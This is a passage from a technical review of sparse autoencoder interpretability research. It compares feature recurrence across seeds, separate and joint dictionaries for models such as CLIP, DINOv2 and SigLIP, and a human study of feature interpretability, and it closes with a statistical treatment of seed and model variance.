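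Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter rule requiring one-to-one matches in both encoder and decoder. Two runs shared 42% of their features in a small language model, Pythia 160M, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was four times larger. Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

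This matters for comparisons between objectives because different models may need different sparsity to reach the same reconstruction quality. In the GPT-2 experiments, raising $K$ from 32 to 80 lowered the share of stable features from 62% to 50%. If CLIP needs a higher $K$ than DINO, CLIP's features may recur less often for that reason alone.

The information a feature carries can be present even when the feature itself is missing. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features lay in similar subspaces across runs, even though the individual directions changed. For example, two sets of four perpendicular features can span the same four-dimensional space even if no pair with one feature from each set has a cosine above 0.5, so matching features one by one would find nothing in common. The unstable features also contributed much less than the stable ones to reconstruction and to the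 language model's predictions.

There are fewer measurements for vision. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on DINOv2 with four seeds and found an average cosine of around 0.5 between matched features. They interpret this as roughly half the concepts reappearing across seeds, but an average of 0.5 could also mean that every feature changed somewhat. They made the dictionaries much more stable by building each direction from weighted averages of real activations.

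*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured recurrence in six vision transformers, using two seeds and a looser threshold of 0.5. The share of recurring features was 50% in CLIP, 77% in SigLIP, 51% in DINOv3, 84% in DINOv2 and 80% in a supervised ViT-B. The differences between CLIP and SigLIP and between DINOv3 and DINOv2 are about as large as any in the study, so seed variation measured in one model can't serve as the baseline for another.

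### Separate dictionaries and joint ones

Researchers can train a separate dictionary for each model and match the features afterwards. Different models have no shared axes, so decoder directions can be compared only within one model. To match features across models, researchers have to use behaviour, such as the correlation between two features' activations on the same image patches. This assumes that features that activate together represent the same thing, but a wheel feature and a car-window feature may also be correlated. One-to-one matching also assumes that the models divide concepts in the same way. Because both dictionaries vary with their random seeds, this approach tends to understate how much two models share.

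The alternative is to train one dictionary on several models. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised ViT. Each model has its own encoder $\Psi^{(i)}$ and decoder $\mathbf{D}^{(i)}$, but all three share a list of 6,144 features. At every step, training picks one model $i$, encodes its activations $\mathbf{A}^{(i)}$, and tries to reconstruct the activations of every model from the result:

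$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j}\big\lVert \mathbf{A}^{(j)} - \Psi^{(i)}\big(\mathbf{A}^{(i)}\big)\,\mathbf{D}^{(j)}\big\rVert_F$$

This comparison assumes that the activations cover the same patches and have comparable scales. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore removed class tokens, resampled DINOv2's patch grid to match the other models' grids, and standardised each model's activations.

Crosscoders also learn a shared dictionary, but usually compute each feature from all the networks' activations together. A feature can then have a large decoder vector for one network and a near-zero one for another. Thasarathan and colleagues note that concurrent work used crosscoders to compare a model before and after fine-tuning.

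Training one dictionary jointly on several models can overstate what they share, because shared features can reduce the training error more. Three models give nine encoder-decoder pairings. A feature present in all three can reduce the error in all nine pairings, while one found only in DINOv2 can help in just one. Because the dictionary has limited space, it will tend to leave out features that distinguish the models. The joint dictionary explained 77% of the variance in DINOv2, 61% in SigLIP and 59% in the supervised ViT, compared with about 80%, 70% and 70% for separate autoencoders. Some model-specific features may be in the variance the joint dictionary did not explain.

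The same feature number may represent different content in different models. Thasarathan and colleagues generated images that most strongly activated a "brown grass" feature in each model, and the images for some models included birds.

*Firing entropy*, the first of two measures of sharing, is 1 when a feature fires equally often in all three models and 0 when it fires in only one. More than 1,000 features scored 1, and a second group scored near 0.6, close to the 0.63 expected when a feature fires equally often in two models and never in the third. But the measure doesn't account for where features fire, so a feature that fires on completely different patches in each model can still score 1.

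The second measure fixes this by counting *co-fires*, the patches on which a feature fires in all three models, and dividing that count by the number of times the feature fires in one model. The roughly 100 most important features had proportions of 50% to 80%. The average was lower for DINOv2 (27%) than for SigLIP (34%) or the supervised ViT (33%), which Thasarathan and colleagues take as a sign that DINOv2 shares fewer concepts. But a feature's co-fire count is the same for every model, so DINOv2's proportion could be lower simply because its features fire more often.

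The joint dictionary also differed greatly from separately trained ones. At the 0.5 threshold that Colin and colleagues used, only 23% of its features had a match in SigLIP's own dictionary, 26% in DINOv2's and 38% in the supervised model's. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. Some of the mismatch must come from the random seed, but they didn't measure how much, because they compared the overlap with random vectors instead of a second separate autoencoder. The seed is unlikely to explain all of it, because Colin and colleagues found 77% to 84% recurrence for similar models, though with a more lenient matching rule.

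### Features found in some models and not others

Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and Copacabana's patterned pavement, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another CLIP feature responded to accidents in both photographs and cartoons. The closest DINOv2 features didn't represent the same concepts, and the closest match for Brazil responded most strongly to lamps. They conclude that language supervision produces cultural and abstract concepts that purely visual training does not.

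These are good examples of what CLIP represents, but weak evidence that DINOv2 lacks the concepts. The researchers found them by manual inspection and reported one autoencoder per model. DINOv2 might represent Brazil through several features together, or an autoencoder trained with another seed might learn a single feature for it. A linear probe trained to distinguish Brazilian scenes from other South American ones would test for the concept without relying on either autoencoder. CLIP and DINOv2 were also trained on different images, so even if DINOv2 does lack a concept, the cause could be the data rather than the objective.

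Some features in the joint dictionary fired only in DINOv2, for converging lines, depth and the corners of boxes. SigLIP's specialised features included one for both star shapes and the printed word "star". Thasarathan and colleagues attribute the DINOv2 features to its matching of image views and its masked prediction, and the SigLIP feature to its training on captions. The link between captions and printed words is plausible and consistent with the text paths that Ding and colleagues found in CLIP's circuits. However, the three models differ in training images, amount of training and patch size as well as objective.

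The choice of autoencoder can change which model appears most interpretable. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) had a language model infer each feature's meaning from captions of image patches and then predict where the feature would activate in other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, and the table averages it over three image datasets. Matching pursuit picks features one at a time, each chosen to account for what the earlier ones left unexplained in the activation.

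| Autoencoder | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| TopK | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

SigLIP ranks first in the top row and last in the bottom row. Under a different measure, based on the similarity of the images that activate a feature, the supervised model ranks first with all three autoencoders. Reporting only one autoencoder and one score could therefore produce almost any ranking of the three models.

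### A human study of six vision transformers

In May 2026, Colin and colleagues tested whether people can understand the features of two supervised models and four foundation models. They analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed quality checks. For each model, they trained a TopK autoencoder on ImageNet with $K = 38$ and selected the features that mattered most to an ImageNet classifier on 559 photographs.

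Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps of where it fired. In one task, they clicked where they expected it to fire in a new image, and a score of 50 was chance. In the other, they described the feature in words. *Plausibility* measures how well a description fits the images, and chance is 0.19. *Agreement* measures how similar different people's descriptions are.

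| Model | Location | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| Supervised ViT-S/16 | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

All four foundation models scored below the supervised ViT-B on every measure in the table. The autoencoder's seed probably doesn't explain this, because keeping only features that recurred with a second seed changed the location scores by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised models still scored highest. The result conflicts with the TopK row from Chiaburu and colleagues, but their TopK autoencoders kept about 20% of features active, compared with 0.5% here.

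Colin and colleagues argue that neither language supervision nor self-supervision causes the gap, since it appears with both, and attribute it to "foundation-style pretraining itself". This doesn't identify a cause, because the foundation models were also all trained without category labels and on much larger image collections. The objective family alone can't explain the scores either, because models in the same family also differ. On location, SigLIP scores 8.3 points below CLIP and DINOv2 scores 8.6 below DINOv3, while the supervised ViT-B leads CLIP by only 6.3.

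The test may also favour supervised models, because the autoencoders, photographs and feature selection all depend on ImageNet, whose categories these models learn to separate. Distillation could have affected the two DINO models, but a model can score low without it, since SigLIP wasn't distilled and scored almost the same as DINOv2.

The best predictor of interpretability was how tightly a feature's activity was concentrated in the image, with a rank correlation of 0.91 with the location score. DINOv3's Gram anchoring might encourage such features by preserving local detail. With six models, this is a promising hypothesis, and the following additions would help separate it from the other explanations:

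| Question | Model or test to add | Informative result |
|---|---|---|
| Is it the objective? | DINOv2 ViT-B trained directly on ImageNet | A location score near 71 would point to the objective; one near 86 would point to data or distillation |
| Is it web data? | Supervised ViT-B trained on web images with machine-made labels | A score well below 86 would implicate the images or labels |
| Is it distillation? | DINOv2 ViT-B trained directly on LVD-142M | A score well above 71 would implicate distillation |
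| Is it Gram anchoring? | DINOv3 ViT-B trained directly, with and without it | A higher score with it would support the locality explanation |
| Is it the ImageNet test? | The same six models, with autoencoders and photographs from EcoSet | A smaller supervised lead would suggest a home advantage |

### Separating three sources of variation

Comparing features, like comparing circuits, requires a baseline for how much they differ between model seeds, but it also requires one for how much they differ between autoencoder seeds. Suppose researchers train several CLIP and DINO models on the same images and match features by their activity on the same patches. The percentages below are invented.

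| Dictionaries compared | DINO | CLIP | Average matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, different autoencoder seeds | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Same objective, different model seeds | 68% | 52% | 60% |
| Different objectives | – | – | 45% |

Of the 55% unmatched in the bottom row, 30 points appear even when the model stays the same, another 10 come from changing the model's seed, and the objective accounts for the remaining 15. A study with only that row might attribute all 55 points to the objective. Every row must use the same matching rule, so decoder cosines are unsuitable because they work only within one model. Universality scores like those of Mahner and colleagues need the same baselines if they use autoencoder features.

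The same two baselines apply to a single score per dictionary, such as the location score in the human study. Let $\sigma_M$ be the standard deviation between models with the same objective, and $\sigma_S$ the standard deviation between autoencoders trained on one model. With $M$ models per objective and $S$ autoencoders per model, the difference between two objectives has standard error

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{M}\left(\sigma_M^2+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{S}\right)}$$

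Nobody has measured $\sigma_M$ for human interpretability. If it were 3 points and $\sigma_S$ were 2, the standard errors would be:

| Models per objective | Autoencoders per model | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 1 | 2.1 |

As with repeated fine-tuning, extra autoencoders on one model can't replace extra models. With these values, reliably detecting a gap the size of the supervised ViT-B's 6.3-point lead over CLIP would take six models per objective with one autoencoder each, or five models with two autoencoders each.
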